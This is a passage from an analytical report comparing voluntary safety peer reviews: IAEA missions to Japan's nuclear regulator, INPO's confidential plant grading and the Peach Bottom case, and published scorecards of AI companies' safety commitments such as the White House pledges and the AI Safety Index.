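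The IAEA encourages hosts to invite a follow-up mission within four years to check what they have done about the findings. The host also largely controls publication. After a 2019 mission to Britain, ministers had to agree before the report was published, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA completes first full-scope IRRS mission to the UK* (2019).

### Japan's regulator in 2007

In 2007, Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the economy ministry and attached to the agency there that promoted nuclear energy. The IAEA team nevertheless judged NISA "effectively independent" of that agency, and suggested only that the law could make this clearer. It reasoned that the law required the minister to put safety before promotion, and that the ministry had based its strategic plan on the same priority. This was evidence of compliance on paper, and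 the team did not describe a case in which safety had taken priority over promotion when the two conflicted.

The reviewers were more critical of how Japan divided regulatory work between NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission, which wrote safety guides and double-checked NISA's licensing decisions. They recommended that Japan clarify the two bodies' roles. After the Fukushima accident, The Japan Times (2011) correctly reported that the IAEA had advised Japan in 2007 to clarify these roles. It also wrote that the IAEA had advised Japan to preserve its regulator's independence, but the reviewers had been satisfied on that point.

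The team also recommended that inspectors be allowed to inspect at any time. Inspectors could enter a plant whenever they liked, but the law let them inspect only in set periods. Outside those periods, they sometimes relied on what the team called a "gentlemen's agreement" with the company.

The review team thought that NISA tended to overrule the companies rather than listen to them, and encouraged it to build mutual trust. In 2012, however, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded after 900 hours of hearings that NISA's relationship with Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima plants, amounted to "regulatory capture", as Nuclear Engineering International reported. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a regulator can be fussy about equipment and paperwork and still give way on anything that would cost a company a lot of money. But a team that spends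 six days with a regulator will notice the fussiness much more easily than the concessions.

The most serious gap concerned accidents worse than those a plant's designers had planned for. The reviewers noted that Japan had no legal rules on them, because officials considered the plants safe enough already, and that companies took precautions voluntarily. They suggested that NISA "continue to develop" its approach. Japan had also kept emergency planning out of its review, while Britain, France, Germany, Russia, the United States and three other countries had the IAEA's emergency standard included in theirs.

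### The follow-up that never came

NISA invited a follow-up mission and then called it off. The government's Investigation Committee on the accident interviewed NISA officials and reconstructed the events in *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, a chapter of its final report. In August 2009 NISA asked the IAEA to return the following February, and the two sides held a preparatory meeting in September. On 25 November NISA wrote again to postpone the visit, saying that it needed time to plan how to deal with the findings and that it expected more work on earthquake safety.

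The second reason was genuine. An earthquake had damaged the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in July 2007, a few weeks after the reviewers visited it, and NISA had been checking the earthquake safety of Japan's plants ever since. But one of the officials responsible also admitted to the committee that they had made little progress on the IAEA's findings. They had agreed to invite the mission once they were confident they had progress to show, which they thought would take two or three years.

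Japan's nuclear regulator, NISA, had not renewed its invitation for an international safety review mission when a tsunami cut off power and cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant on 11 March 2011. Three reactors melted down, and more than 160,000 people had to flee.

A visit in February 2010 would probably not have prevented the accident. The 2007 findings did not address tsunami height, and 13 months is a short time to write new rules and make companies pay to comply. The follow-up team could still have reported that NISA had done little, and a newspaper or an opposition politician could have used that report to embarrass the agency. NISA avoided this by postponing the visit.

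OSART missions did not visit Fukushima Daiichi either. The inquiry counted five missions to Japan between 1988 and 2009, including one to Fukushima Daini, a few kilometres down the coast.

The IAEA spent three years on its own report, which it released in September 2015. It found that Japan had not made clear which body could issue binding instructions on safety, that inspections followed a rigid programme, and that the rules on severe accidents lagged behind international practice. The 2007 team had noticed all three problems but gave them too little priority. *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety*, an annex to the 2015 report, records that the 2007 mission commended Japan for updating its laws, but does not mention its verdict on independence.

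### The same advice, nine years later

Japan abolished NISA in 2012 and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is separate from the economy ministry. It invited a new IRRS mission in January 2016. The team of 19 experts from 17 countries praised the regulator's independence and transparency, according to the IAEA (2016), but found that inspectors still lacked free access to plants. Claims Journal (2016) reported that Philippe Jamet, who had given the IAEA's closing remarks at the end of the 2007 mission, said inspectors should have access to every part of every plant at any time. It also reported that a Japanese regulator who assisted the 2016 team told reporters that the 2007 mission had raised the same issue and Japan had never acted on it.

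This time the government acted. By April 2016 the authority planned to change the law in 2017 and have the changes in force by 2020, to carry out the IAEA's recommendations (Insurance Journal, 2016). A follow-up team found in January 2020 that inspectors had gained the right to make unannounced visits at any time.

Japan took 13 years to carry out one recommendation. The two missions gave nearly the same advice, but between them Japan had a nuclear disaster and replaced its regulator. The old regulator, NISA, had been content to leave the matter alone. The new one wanted stronger powers, and the 2016 review helped it argue for them. The review probably sped up a reform that the accident had made possible, much as the OECD's report on Britain seems to have sped up the Bribery Act.

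A third full mission visited Japan from 26 January to 6 February 2026. The IAEA sent its report on 6 May, and the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026) was online within a week. Japan's Permanent Mission in Vienna (2026) told the IAEA that the team had observed "a highly independent regulator with clear leadership". The IAEA was also satisfied with NISA's independence in 2007, so such praise is weaker evidence than the inspectors' new powers, which outsiders can check in the law.

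### How much advice countries follow

Public figures on how much of a mission's advice the host carries out are rare, but Britain has one. Its 2019 mission produced 24 recommendations, and the team that returned in January 2024 closed 19 of them, or 79 per cent, according to the UK government's *Nuclear and radiological safety*. The visiting team decides which recommendations to close, so the figure is more reliable than a government's own assessment. But IRRS teams can also close a recommendation when work is under way and they are confident that the host will finish it, so some of the 19 may not have been fully carried out.

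Figures like this also have the selection problem, because governments choose when to invite the follow-up. Suppose that ten countries each receive 20 recommendations. Five of them carry out 16 and invite the team back, while the other five carry out only four and postpone for that reason. The returning teams would close 80 per cent of the recommendations they checked, although the ten countries together had carried out only half. The Japanese officials gave the same reason for postponing their follow-up.

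Prompt follow-up was not universal in the early years, and postponement may have been fairly common. The Japanese inquiry's list of the main missions shows six countries that had their first full review between 2006 and 2008. Of these, Britain, France and Spain had a second visit before the Fukushima accident, but Australia, Germany and Japan did not. Germany's first review was only two and a half years old at the time, so its follow-up was not really late. The list covers only the main missions and doesn't show how many countries never invited one.

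### Questions under a treaty

Countries that never invite a mission may still have to answer questions from other governments. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994 and in force since 1996, requires each party to report on how it keeps its nuclear plants safe. The other parties read the report and send written questions. They then meet in Vienna for two weeks, where small groups of countries discuss each report. The meetings began in 1999 and usually take place every three years, although the parties merged two of them because of the pandemic. The discussions are confidential, and the convention has no penalties.

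The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2026) on the tenth meeting, held from 13 to 24 April 2026, shows that some countries take the duty more seriously than others. Of the 98 parties, 87 attended, 13 sent no report, and 11 sent theirs late. Thirty-three asked no questions, but the others asked 5,481 in writing, and the countries concerned answered all but 79.

None of the 13 countries that sent no report has a nuclear power plant, so their failure to report is less alarming. The cases of Bangladesh and China are more worrying. Bangladesh was building its first plants and did not answer the questions it received, and China, which has one of the world's largest nuclear industries, sent its report late. Iran has run a nuclear power plant at Bushehr since 2011 but is not a party to the convention.

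Criticism at the meeting was mild. The groups recorded 229 good practices or areas of good performance, and 221 challenges and suggestions, which is fewer than three criticisms for each country that presented. Switzerland's nuclear inspectorate announced four areas of good performance and one challenge, the long-term supply of experts (ENSI, 2026). Each group had to agree on its findings by consensus, and its members included the countries under review. In the OECD's bribery reviews, by contrast, the country under review can't block a report. The parties also noted that the groups had judged countries by different methods, despite new checklists meant to make the results consistent.

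The rule on publication is better because a government that wants secrecy has to ask for it. The IAEA puts every national report online 90 days after the meeting unless the country objects. Twelve countries had already published theirs on the IAEA's website before the meeting.

Russia's occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant since March 2022 has tested the procedure more severely. In its *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026), the UK government said that the occupation prevented the Ukrainian authorities from regulating the plant. The summary, which all the parties had to approve, includes an unnamed country's report that it had lost control of one of its installations in an armed conflict, and a footnote adds that some parties disagreed. The parties could discuss the danger but could not agree to say in the summary who had caused it.

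### Attempts to make reviews binding

The Fukushima accident gave supporters of stronger reviews their best opportunity. In June 2011 the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, proposed that international experts check about one in ten of the world's reactors, chosen at random, over three years. Random selection would have prevented companies from keeping reviewers away from their worst plants. Governments with large nuclear industries resisted. The Action Plan that the IAEA's members endorsed that September instead asked each country with nuclear plants to voluntarily host at least one OSART mission within three years.

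Switzerland then proposed an amendment to the convention that would have required countries to build new plants with the aim of preventing accidents and limiting releases of radiation. Countries would also have had to apply the same objectives to existing plants, which was the more expensive requirement. In April 2014 the parties agreed to hold a conference on the proposal, and it met in Vienna on 9 February 2015.

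The United States and Russia opposed the amendment. American officials argued that parliaments would take years to ratify it, and that the effort would distract governments from taking full part in the existing reviews. Some diplomats also feared that a more punitive treaty would discourage countries already reluctant to undergo peer review, according to *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*. Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss inspectorate, replied that the opposition was mainly political and that many countries feared the cost of refitting old plants.

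The conference instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety by consensus, without voting on the amendment. The declaration contains similar principles but is not legally binding. It calls for new plants to be safe enough that an accident would not require long-term protective measures outside the site, and for owners to improve old plants as far as possible, according to the German Environment Ministry's *Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety adopted*. In Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*, Wanner said the goal of improving nuclear safety worldwide had not been achieved. In *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, published on the website of his own inspectorate, ENSI, he called the result "a success for nuclear safety worldwide". His first assessment seems more accurate, because the declaration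 left the cost of upgrades to each government's discretion. It did give reviewers a common text to ask about, and in 2026 the parties again confirmed that they followed its principles.

### The European Union's legal duty

The European Union had already written very similar objectives into law. A July 2014 directive requires member states to invite an international peer review of their regulator and safety laws at least every ten years. Those with nuclear installations must also take part in a joint review of one safety topic at least every six years. If an accident forces a country to take emergency measures outside a plant, it must invite a review without undue delay. The European Commission can take a government to court for ignoring these duties. The directive mainly guarantees that reviews happen. Governments must follow up relevant findings, but the reviewers can't order a plant to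 close.

The first topical review, in 2017 and 2018, covered the ageing of reactors. Sixteen EU countries took part, along with Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine, which joined voluntarily. The reviewers found no major deficiencies in how countries managed ageing at power plants, but they found that research reactors received less systematic attention and that operators needed to do more to inspect pipes hidden underground or in concrete. They published the findings for each country, and the national regulators then drew up action plans. A second review, on fire protection, began in 2023.

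Because participation was a legal duty, EU governments with reactors could not wait until they had good news to report. It is harder to say whether plants became safer as a result. Regulators were already studying ageing because many European reactors were nearing the end of their original design lives, and an action plan shows only what a country intends to do.

### Whether privacy brings candour

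Supporters of voluntary and confidential reviews argue that officials speak more openly to colleagues who come to help, and that only an invited team will get proper access to plants and staff. The 2007 mission offers some support for this, since NISA's staff told the reviewers about weak inspection powers and a shortage of experience in some areas, and discussed past cover-ups by power companies.

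But the cover-ups were already public knowledge in Japan, and the government published the mission's report that December, so officials did not need permanent secrecy to discuss them frankly. The officials seem to have been less frank, or the reviewers less curious, about NISA's dealings with the companies it regulated. Confidentiality may help bring out technical weaknesses that officials want to fix, but it does little to expose problems that benefit both the regulator and the industry, because neither has a reason to raise them.

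Publishing the 2007 report also had little effect. It was on NISA's website, with a draft Japanese translation, for more than three years before the accident. It contained no grade or ranking and its tone was polite, so a journalist would have needed to know the subject well to see that the passage on severe accidents mattered more than the praise around it.

Critics of the voluntary system say that the weakest countries stay away. Japan shows that a country can also accept reviews but avoid the most awkward parts by narrowing the scope and delaying the follow-up. The convention's reporting rules favor countries that stay away. In 2026 the parties had to describe how they had responded to the findings of earlier international missions, which puts some pressure on a government that has hosted one, but a government that has never invited a mission has no findings to report on. The parties could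 remove this advantage by requiring every country with a nuclear plant to report when it last hosted a mission, what it left out of the scope, and whether it has invited the team back.

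## Peer review inside the nuclear industry

A government can avoid the IAEA's missions by not inviting them, but no American company that runs a nuclear power plant has stayed out of the industry's own reviews. The companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. Its inspectors visit every nuclear plant in the country, grade it from 1 to 5, and report the grades to the companies' chief executives. Everyone with a licence to build or run a commercial plant has belonged to INPO continuously, according to the institute's own chapter in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) from the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO is a closer precedent for AI developers than any review of governments because its members are firms.

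### Why the companies wanted inspections

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Joseph Rees writes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), his book on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), that each nuclear company had until then behaved like an "island unto itself", and that the industry afterwards united against "a mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities". The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies, quotes Rees and agrees that the nuclear companies acted out of self-interest.

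A second accident at any plant could have turned voters and regulators against the whole industry, so careful companies had a stake in how careless ones behaved. Each company was still tempted to skimp on safety, since the others would bear part of the damage from its mistakes. Inspections gave the careful companies a way to put pressure on the rest. The presidential commission on the accident also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", and two months later the companies created INPO.

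### How INPO grades a plant

In 2010 an INPO team had about 20 members. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from nuclear companies for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks on data the plant had sent, two weeks at the site, and another week or two on its report. INPO returned every two years. NRC inspectors check whether a plant obeys federal rules, whereas INPO's look more broadly at how well people run it, for instance by watching operators at work in a simulator. INPO also matches the industry's salaries, which government agencies often can't.

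The National Commission reported that about 40 per cent of sites got a 1, the best grade, and 40 to 50 per cent got a 2. Most of the rest got a 3 or a 4. Once a year INPO's president gathers the chief executives in a private room and reveals the grade of every site. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO names only the plants with a 1, an honour that one former executive compared to an Academy Award.

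Peer review inside the nuclear industry relies on embarrassment before peers, as the OECD's bribery reviews do. But a chief executive, unlike a delegate from a justice ministry, can order the repairs and pay for them.

A poor grade also makes insurance more expensive. Nuclear companies insure their plants with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that covers plant damage, site cleanup and replacement electricity. NEIL charges less for plants with good INPO grades. It also expects its customers to belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight, and none has ever left INPO to test this. The National Commission calls the arrangement a "tremendous financial incentive" but does not give the size of the discount, so it is hard to tell how much of the pressure comes from premiums.

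The GAO, which audits for Congress, reported in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) that NEIL received INPO's evaluation reports but that the insurers covering the companies' liability for harm to the public did not.

If a company ignores INPO's findings, INPO's chief executive can approach the company's chief executive and then its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership.

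### Peach Bottom

INPO's best-known success was at the Philadelphia Electric Company's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. On 11 January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to a committee of the company's board describing what INPO had found there over three years. He marked the letter private, but the company's president, Austin (1988), forwarded it to the NRC, so outsiders can now read the kind of document INPO normally keeps secret.

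In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found declining performance. They told the company's leaders that supervisors were unwilling to confront bad work, and that plant managers expected head office to overrule them if they enforced high standards. INPO returned a year later, sooner than normal. Pate wrote to the chief executive, James Everett, that standards were "unacceptably low", and INPO gave the plant a 5, the worst grade INPO gives. Everett's managers were defensive when they met the inspectors, so Pate wrote again. In April 1986, after operators mishandled control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction, he met Everett and Austin privately. That October INPO found some improvement and raised the grade to 4.

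The NRC was worried too. It fined the company $200,000 in June 1986 for operator errors, and the NRC's chairman met Everett privately in November.

These warnings achieved little. The company responded with improvement plans and reorganisations, and Pate later concluded that its managers, from the top down, had played down or ignored problems. NEIL had been entitled to INPO's reports on the company since 1984, so any increase in premiums from the bad grades was not enough to change the company's conduct. The National Commission says a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom ran for more than a year after receiving that grade.

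In late 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric to work alongside its shifts and make the operators more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers told the company's managers how the operators were behaving. When that had no effect, they went to the NRC, which ordered the plant to shut down on 31 March 1987. According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), it did so because control room operators had been inattentive and managers had failed to identify and correct the problem.

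The National Commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown and lists sleeping employees among INPO's findings. Pate's letter gives INPO a smaller role, attributing the order to reports of operators asleep on shift and crediting the engineers with alerting the NRC. His chronology mentions no sleeping operators before that date. INPO had diagnosed weak management early and correctly, but it seems to have missed the sleeping operators, the most alarming symptom, perhaps because operators could stay awake during the two weeks that inspectors spent at a plant.

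INPO had much more influence once the plant was shut. At Everett's request it formed a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the recovery. In August Pate told the board's committee that the company's plan might satisfy the NRC but that the improvements were "not likely to be sustained", because nothing fundamental had changed at head office. In September the company's managers told the NRC's commissioners that the problems were mainly at the plant, but the NRC rejected this. INPO inspected again and gave another 5. When INPO's team presented its findings on head office in October, Everett asked why they were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

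The company also tried to keep INPO from reading its internal interviews about the sleeping operators, but gave way in December after Pate insisted. INPO's reviewer found seven inches of paper describing operators playing video games, fighting with rubber bands and, on one occasion, all sleeping in the control room at once.

In a letter to the board a month later, Pate blamed head office and pointed out that the company had removed operators and plant managers from their jobs but apparently nobody at headquarters. He asked for every director to receive a copy, and separately asked Everett to give copies to NEIL, the companies that owned shares in the plant, and the heads of the NRC. INPO was now using a limited form of publicity, sharing its criticism with people who could hurt the company financially or take away its licence.

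Austin told the NRC on 29 January that the letter raised "no new substantive issues". He resigned on 3 February, according to TMIA, a campaign group named after Three Mile Island. Two weeks later a rival in New Jersey lent its head of nuclear operations, Corbin McNeill, to run the company's plants until Peach Bottom could restart, according to the NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Co. Realignment of Nuclear Management* (1988). On 7 March the board elected Joseph Paquette as president, and Everett announced that he would retire in April, according to a press release Paquette (1988) sent to the NRC. Everett had planned to stay on the board but left in October, the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported.

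The board was under other pressure besides the letter. The NRC's chairman, Zech (1988), told the Senate in May that INPO's criticisms were similar to the NRC's own, and that the NRC had not yet accepted any version of the restart plan. The company was also paying for replacement electricity every day. By the time the NRC voted to allow a restart in 1989, the shutdown had cost it about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. These losses gave the directors reason to change the leadership even without the letter. Still, Everett and Austin had kept their jobs through three years of private criticism and ten months of shutdown, and both were on their way out within eight weeks of the letter. The letter probably settled who was to blame. INPO could not have brought about their departure alone, because the directors listened only after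 the NRC had closed the plant.

### Whether INPO made plants safer

American plants have improved. The National Commission reported far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s, and radiation figures six times lower. By the end of 2024 the median plant could produce more than 93 per cent of its maximum output, according to INPO's chapter in the NRC's report. But the rate of sudden shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows, and INPO admits that the industry is struggling to meet its target of halving serious events from their 2021 level.

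It is much harder to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare members with. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) found that the risk of unplanned outages, most of which begin with a sudden shutdown that strains the equipment, fell after Three Mile Island. But simple comparisons over time don't help much, because the accident also led the NRC to tighten its rules at almost the same time as INPO was founded.

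Market reform is another possible cause. When American states restructured their electricity markets, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent producers. A utility with regulated prices could often recover the cost of an outage from its customers, but an independent producer lost the income. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to keep their plants running. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold and those that were not, and found that safety improved after the sales. Her summary for LSE (2014), a university blog, lists fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, though she calls the estimates noisy because such events are rare. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected problems in the data and methods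 of this line of research and found a much smaller and less significant effect.

Neither result measures INPO's effect. INPO inspected both the plants that changed hands and those that didn't, so comparing the two groups cancels out any benefit it brought to both. If Lei and Tsai are right, market reform explains little of the improvement, leaving more to be explained by INPO, the regulator and the companies' growing experience.

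A better test would compare plants that narrowly got a 3 with plants that narrowly got a 2, and follow both through the NRC's public inspection results. Researchers can't do this because INPO keeps its grades secret, so the favourable evidence comes mostly from people who know INPO well. In March 2026 Michael King, the NRC's most senior staff official, said that INPO had sometimes noticed worsening performance at a plant before the NRC did (NRC transcript, *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety*, 2026). He was sharing a stage with INPO's president, but a regulator has little reason to credit another organisation with noticing problems first.

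Reviews of management can also miss faults in the machinery. According to the GAO, the NRC carried out special inspections in the early 1980s that resembled INPO's but were less comprehensive. An NRC team inspected the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio this way in the summer of 1984. The following year, a series of equipment failures and operator errors there disabled the system that supplies water to carry heat away from the reactor. The NRC then replaced these inspections with detailed checks of individual safety systems.

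### The World Association of Nuclear Operators

After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, companies in other countries drew the same lesson that American companies had drawn from Three Mile Island. In 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which now has about 130 members. Like INPO's, its review teams include staff from other companies and report in confidence. INPO runs WANO's Atlanta centre, one of four regional centres. The Atlanta centre's members include companies from Canada, China, Romania and South Africa.

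Unlike INPO, WANO has no single regulator that can close a member's plant and no single insurer that all its members need. INPO's president, Robert Willard, told the NRC conference that the Atlanta centre performed best of WANO's four centres, largely because of its American members. That would fit the idea that peer review works better when a strong regulator and an insurer back it. But Willard is also the Atlanta centre's vice chairman, and American plants may do well for other reasons, such as money and long experience.

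Tokyo Electric Power belonged to WANO when the tsunami struck Fukushima in 2011. WANO's reviewers concentrated on how staff ran a plant day to day and did not assess its design, so it was not their job to check whether its sea defences were high enough. They also did not look closely at how a company would cope with an accident worse than the plant was designed to handle. The IAEA's 2007 mission to Japan had noticed that gap but treated it as minor.

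After the Fukushima accident, WANO's members agreed to add emergency planning, severe accidents and some aspects of design to the reviews. They also agreed to have each plant reviewed at least every four years, to let WANO give each plant an overall grade, and to have their head offices reviewed. Peach Bottom had shown more than 20 years earlier why head offices mattered. WANO does not publish its grades, so outsiders can't check whether the new reviews find weaknesses that the old ones missed.

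### Who should see the grades

Critics object that secrecy protects the industry from the public it puts at risk. INPO doesn't tell people who live near a plant when it rates that plant a 4. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the companies it inspects fund it. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself".

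The GAO found only part of this to be true. Its auditors saw no evidence in 1991 that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But in 1982 the NRC had cut its special team inspections from ten the year before to between three and six a year, because INPO was doing similar work. The NRC also published about 90 safety notices a year, and over two years it held back about 12 more because INPO had already warned the companies. One would have covered faulty settings on a type of relief valve at three plants. The public did not get the warning, although much of the underlying information was available in the companies' own reports to the NRC.

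INPO's officials defended secrecy to the GAO by arguing, as supporters of the IAEA's missions do, that people speak more openly in private. They added that companies facing publicity would become defensive and aim only to satisfy the law. INPO also measures plants against standards well above the legal minimum, so a published list of shortfalls could make a safe plant look dangerous. A federal court accepted a similar argument in 1990, when it let the NRC withhold INPO's reports on particular incidents.

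The argument for confidentiality is convincing for what employees tell inspectors, but weaker for the grade, which INPO could publish without quoting anybody. It also assumes that companies are candid in private. Philadelphia Electric's executives were defensive in private for three years, then tried to withhold documents from INPO. The engineers who exposed the sleeping operators got results by going outside private channels.

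Willard told the NRC conference that INPO had not been very transparent with the NRC 13 years earlier but was much more so now, and that both had benefited. His approval is some evidence that sharing more with the regulator has not made the companies less frank. INPO also monitors plants continuously instead of relying on a visit every couple of years.

At the same conference, King said that the NRC was considering ambitious changes to its oversight, including where it could do less, because the industry had performed so well for so long. That reasoning assumes the companies could sustain their performance on their own. At Peach Bottom, INPO had correctly diagnosed the problems more than two years before the NRC's order made the company's directors act. The NRC publishes its inspection results and INPO does not, so lighter oversight would also leave outsiders with less information about whether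 standards were slipping.

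## Public scores of AI companies' promises

Academics and campaigners grade AI companies and publish the scores. They have no right to inspect the companies on site and work mostly from what each company chooses to disclose. Because the graders are not rival developers, their scores are public listing without peer review. INPO's inspectors, by contrast, spend two weeks inside a nuclear plant and keep its grade secret.

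### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming) and to share what they learned about risks with one another and with governments. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, and to reward outsiders who reported faults. The remaining commitments were to label AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do, study the risks to society, and use AI to address problems such as cancer and climate change.

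Some of the promises were vague. The companies committed "generally" to goals such as protecting children, without explaining how. The promises also covered only future models, which for the first seven companies meant models more powerful than any then on the market.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed in Seoul in May 2024, were more demanding. Each company promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, to explain how it would stay below them, and not to develop or deploy the model if it could not. The companies also promised to assign responsibility for safety internally and to be open about how they were keeping the pledge. However, each company chose its own thresholds.

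The sixteen companies' safety frameworks were due by the Paris summit in February 2025. According to the Seoul Tracker, a website that followed the pledge, six companies had met it by then, four had partly met it and six had not. Publishing a document is about the easiest promise a company can make, yet ten of the sixteen did not fully keep it on time. Not every framework resulted from the pledge, since Anthropic had published its own in 2023.

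### Thirty questions about the White House pledges

The most careful check on the White House commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, in which Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was about 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, scored lowest, at 13 per cent.

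One indicator is whether a company has a programme to detect insiders who might steal its model weights. The researchers gathered each company's policies, technical reports and blog posts, and ran a standard query through an AI search engine to find anything they had missed. Two of them then scored the company independently, justifying each score with a source and a quotation. Anthropic got the point because its safety policy mentions an insider-risk programme. None of the other 15 companies got it. For Amazon, for example, the researchers found no evidence of a programme that covered its Nova models. The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores overall, or about 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

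These scores are little evidence of how secure a company is. Anthropic's programme might be weak, and Amazon might have an excellent one that it does not write about. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences to thieves. The same doubt applies to the study's lowest result, an average of 17 per cent for protecting model weights, with 11 companies scoring zero. (The results section gives 22.9 per cent, but the company scores average 17.) Wang and colleagues argue that at least one company met each of the three indicators on weight security, so the others could probably disclose more without helping anyone break in.

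The researchers also gave full marks on the four indicators about labelling audio and image content to the half of the companies that make no audio or image models. Without those indicators, the score of the software company Palantir falls from 37 to 27 per cent (7 of 26), and Anthropic's from 80 to 77 per cent (20 of 26). Companies could get credit for helpful steps even when their other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

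The scores fit the argument of Downs and colleagues that parties keep the easy promises. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which they also do to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged to give the American government non-public information about their models.

It is harder to say what the pledges changed, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the eight that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already suited the commitments better, which would be another instance of the selection problem. They recommend that companies report what they have done to carry out a pledge, perhaps six months after making it, so that outsiders can tell whether anything changed.

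### The AI Safety Index

Wang and colleagues scored the companies once, on their promises. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a scorecard now in its fourth edition, and it covers a good deal that no company promised. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, above all AI, publishes it.

For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing. They also sent each company 35 survey questions about matters that companies rarely publish, such as how they protect whistleblowers. Seven outside researchers then read the evidence and gave letter grades in the areas they knew about, weighing the indicators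 as they saw fit. The institute converted the letters to numbers on the American scale, where an A counts as 4 and a D as 1, averaged them within each area and then averaged the six areas. It keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential.

| Company | 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C | C |
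| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D | F | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | not graded | D− | D− |
| xAI | D− | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | not graded | F | D | F |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | not graded | F |
| *Number of indicators* | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |

No company has ever scored above a C+. Letter grades can make small changes look large. OpenAI dropped from a C+ in July 2026 because it scored 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3. The institute's report still lists the grade as a C+ in one sentence.

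Changes in the indicators also make the editions hard to compare. Five of the six original companies improved between 2024 and July 2025, but the institute cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33 in the same period. The 2026 edition added only two, on how companies respond to serious incidents and on military use of their models, both in the area of current harms. Each area counts for a sixth of the overall score, so falling a whole letter in one area lowers a company's overall score by only 0.17 points. xAI fell from a D, which starts at 1.0, to 0.65. The new indicators could explain that whole drop only if its grade for current harms had fallen by more than two letters. The reviewers probably also found faults in other areas, and one of them pointed to "gaping holes" in its testing for dangerous capabilities.

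Most of the evidence comes from the companies, and the institute has to assume that their official reports are truthful. The companies also run many of the tests behind those reports. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards (the safety documents that developers publish with new models) and found that 68 per cent were internal. Few outside evaluators were involved, and the developers funded some of them. The index's reviewers raised a similar concern about the testers whom OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay.

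### Objections to the index

Critics of the index usually say that its authors had made up their minds beforehand. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk from AI, and that several members of the panel, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, share its concerns. The choice of indicators partly supports this criticism, because a company could keep all its promises and still lose marks on two of them. One records whether the company has endorsed a statement, organised by the institute in October 2025, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The other records whether the company answered the institute's survey.

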